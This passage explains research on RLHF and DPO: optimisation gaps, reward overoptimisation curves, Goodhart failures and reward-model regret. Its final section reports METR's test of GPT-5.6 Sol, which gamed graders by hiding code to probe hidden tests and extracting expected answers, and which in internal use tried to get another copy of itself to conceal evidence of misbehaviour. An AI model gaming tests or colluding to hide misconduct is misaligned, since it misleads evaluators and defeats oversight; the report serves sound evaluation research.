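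In the two-answer example, the rewards differ by 1, so under the usual model of preferences people choose the better answer 73% of the time. With unlimited comparisons, DPO would find the optimal probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. With only four comparisons, there is a 29% chance that all of them favour the better answer. If they do, DPO keeps raising that answer's probability towards 1, because a larger difference always fits the four choices better. The training loss falls towards zero while the gap rises towards 0.398, which is more than the reference model's gap. This loses no reward here because the answer is in fact better, but a few comparisons can also favour a bad answer.

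Barla and colleagues note that the guarantees for DPO require data that cover every policy it might choose. Their alternative, PEPO, trains several models on separate parts of the data and gives an answer a high probability only if all of them do. They prove a guarantee for PEPO, for finite tables of prompts and answers, that requires the data to cover only the policy PEPO is meant to match. In tests, PEPO improved on DPO in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also performed well in one with 34 billion.

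Many records contain a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so the β log Z term doesn't cancel. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) train a second network to estimate this term for each prompt, and bound the effect of errors in the estimate. If the estimate is within 0.05 of the value that best fits the trained policy, and the policy gives no answer more than twice as often as it appears in the data, their bound implies a gap of at most 0.1. The bound assumes that training found the best policy for that estimate, so it doesn't cover optimisation error.

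### What researchers have proved about training

Training may not reach the optimum even if researchers know its form. Suppose a prompt has three answers with rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0, and the model gives them 17%, 63% and 20% of the time. REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO, changes the score from which each answer's probability is calculated. The change is proportional to the answer's current probability and to how far its reward is above or below the average. The second answer's score therefore rises more than the best answer's. After one step of size 1, the average reward rises from 0.77 to 0.80, but the best answer's probability falls from 17.0% to 16.8%.

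Huang and colleagues prove that such a decline can become extreme. In their problem, the reference model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but training makes that answer exponentially rare before its probability recovers. To stay within ε of the highest reward, REINFORCE needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with 1/√ε, and no strength of KL penalty prevents this. Sampling 26 answers from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest reward would find the best answer 99% of the time. The proof uses exact gradients and gives each answer its own parameter, so the shortfall is optimisation error rather than a result of limited data or a small network.

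The remedy they study is to regularly replace the reference model with the current policy. In the two-answer example, a second round with β = 0.5 raises the better answer's probability from 0.45 to 0.86, the same value that a single round with β = 0.25 reaches. Each round can then keep a strong penalty, which makes the training problem easier, and the improvements still add up across rounds.

Huang and colleagues prove that such resets give near-optimal policies for simplified versions of PPO and GRPO (which compares several answers to the same prompt). How much training this takes depends on the reference model's coverage. The proof covers models in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, whereas developers often adjust the whole network. It also requires great precision. With a coverage of 100, β = 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the general theorem needs 106 rounds,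 each ending with a KL divergence of at most about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ from its target. Training may work with far less precision, but the theorem wouldn't cover it.

Zhang and Zhang's guarantee for the final policy splits the error into a part that more data can reduce and a remainder that it can't. The remainder combines approximation error, optimisation error and an error that the proof introduces. Its effect can grow with the square of the number of rounds, so longer training needs more accurate fits. The guarantee requires β to be on the order of the maximum number of tokens in an answer, but their experiments use β = 0.01.

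A reward model can slow training even if it ranks every answer correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training takes longer when the answers a language model is likely to give all have similar rewards. The paper's lower limit on training time is proportional to the variance of those rewards to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of a million raises the limit a hundredfold. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model sometimes gave a higher true reward than training on the true reward, because the imperfect model's rewards varied more between answers.

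### What experiments have measured

Experiments usually report accuracy or reward, not the gap to the optimum. Zhang and Zhang trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on five benchmarks. It answered 46.6% of the test problems correctly when trained with their method and regular resets of the reference model, 33.0% when the reference model stayed fixed, and 42.6% when trained with GRPO. This supports the advice to reset the reference, but it doesn't show that the coverage problem in Huang and colleagues' proof caused the difference.

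The result with the fixed reference also gives a rough lower limit on the gap. If the reference model has at least a one-in-a-million chance of solving each test problem, the optimum's penalised score is at least 0.86 on each. The trained model's penalised score can't exceed its accuracy of 0.33, so its average gap would be at least 0.53. This suggests that a model can improve a lot in training and remain far from the optimum. However, nobody has tested the assumption about the reference model, and some of the gap would be estimation error, because the trained model hadn't trained on the test problems.

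### An exact optimum for the wrong reward

Closing the gap to the computed optimum helps only to the extent that the reward is right. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, such as a confident tone. If this feature is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest.

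The table gives the exact optimum for several values of β, so no row contains any optimisation error.

| β | Probability of the best answer | Probability of the worst answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

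As the penalty weakens, probability at first shifts mostly from the second answer to the best one, and then shifts to the worst answer. Suppose developers train with β = 0.02 but stop early, when the policy has the probabilities in the row for 0.1. The policy then has a gap of 0.046 and an average quality of 0.82. If they continue until the gap is zero, the quality falls to 0.47, well below that of the reference model.

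### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. They replaced expensive human judgements with the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. That model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n.

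As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold scores followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

PPO: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at the initial model's level when the KL divergence is four times as large. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n if no answers tie, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to that point and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

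Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons brought little benefit. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the PPO runs, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, although this may depend on the training settings.

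Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in true reward. If this noise has the same variance as the true reward, the true reward keeps rising, on average by half as much as the proxy score. For the true reward to fall, the proxy's errors must be distributed differently or be related to the answers that optimisation favours.

### Later work on the curve

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to study how the highest achievable gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons. In an idealised model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the gain over the reference model grows at most roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Under this bound, increasing M from 600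 to 300,000 would raise the limit set by the data by only about 40%.

Their measurements fit this pattern well. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. But log M without the root explained 99.0%, and the two fits differed clearly only for larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues also found each peak using the gold score, which developers can't do when the true reward is people's judgement.

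They also approximated the optimum for a real model. For each of 128 prompts, they drew 8,192 answers and calculated the optimal weights on those answers exactly, without training a policy. This leaves out answers too rare to appear in the sample. The peak scores followed the same pattern as with best-of-n, so the limit doesn't come from a poor training algorithm.

When a model is trained against an imperfect reward, the true reward can rise and then fall, but it can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, according to work cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). The paper also points out that adding the same constant to every score does no harm. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a model trained on legal questions, the measured accuracy only fell. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while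 accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a model is safe from overoptimisation. By the end, the model used more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail if extreme errors in the reward are common enough. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives 10,000 points to an answer that the reference model gives once in a billion tries. A policy that gives this answer once in a thousand tries earns 10 extra points on average, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only about 0.013. The other 99.9% of its answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues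 found no sign of such extreme errors in the reward models they tested, but they warn that future sources of reward may have them.

Another explanation is distribution shift. Developers train the reward model on answers from the initial language model, then use it to score a policy whose answers become increasingly different. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that retraining the reward model during policy training, with more weight on answers the current policy is likely to give, significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, nevertheless finds that overoptimisation persists across RLHF, DPO and selection methods such as best-of-n.

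### Low error and high regret

Developers often test a reward model by how accurately it picks the better of two answers. Regret, which matters more, is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best achievable true reward. In 2024, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved that low error in the reward model doesn't guarantee low regret.

For example, suppose the reference model gives a good answer worth 1 half of the time and a bad answer worth 0 otherwise. The reward model scores every answer correctly except one bad answer, which comes up once in 10,000 tries and gets a score of 2. The average error is only 0.0002, and a test on random pairs would almost never include that answer. But with β = 0.05, the policy that is optimal for the reward model gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time, so its regret is almost 1, the highest possible. The bound on misstated rewards in the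 first section avoids this problem because it uses the largest error instead of the average. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise finds that accuracy alone may not show how much overoptimisation a reward model will allow.

### Cheating in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Automatic graders can also reward the wrong behaviour. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and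 a day.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

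| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not stated |

The estimated time horizon depends on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours, and it solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if those attempts are excluded and 80% if cheating counts as success. The first rate suggests a time horizon below 20 hours, and the other two suggest one above 20 hours.

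METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The test doesn't show whether training against similar graders taught the model to cheat.

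Based partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI, METR believes that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities aren't significantly beyond those of the best existing models. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's written reasoning and told it about incidents during internal use. In some of these, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR writes that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

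METR is somewhat reassured that the cheating was easy to see and that OpenAI reported the incidents, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. It credits OpenAI with monitoring internal use widely and with not training the model on how its written reasoning looks, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions. But METR would be more worried if later models appeared to cheat much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It says a test before release can't settle this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.
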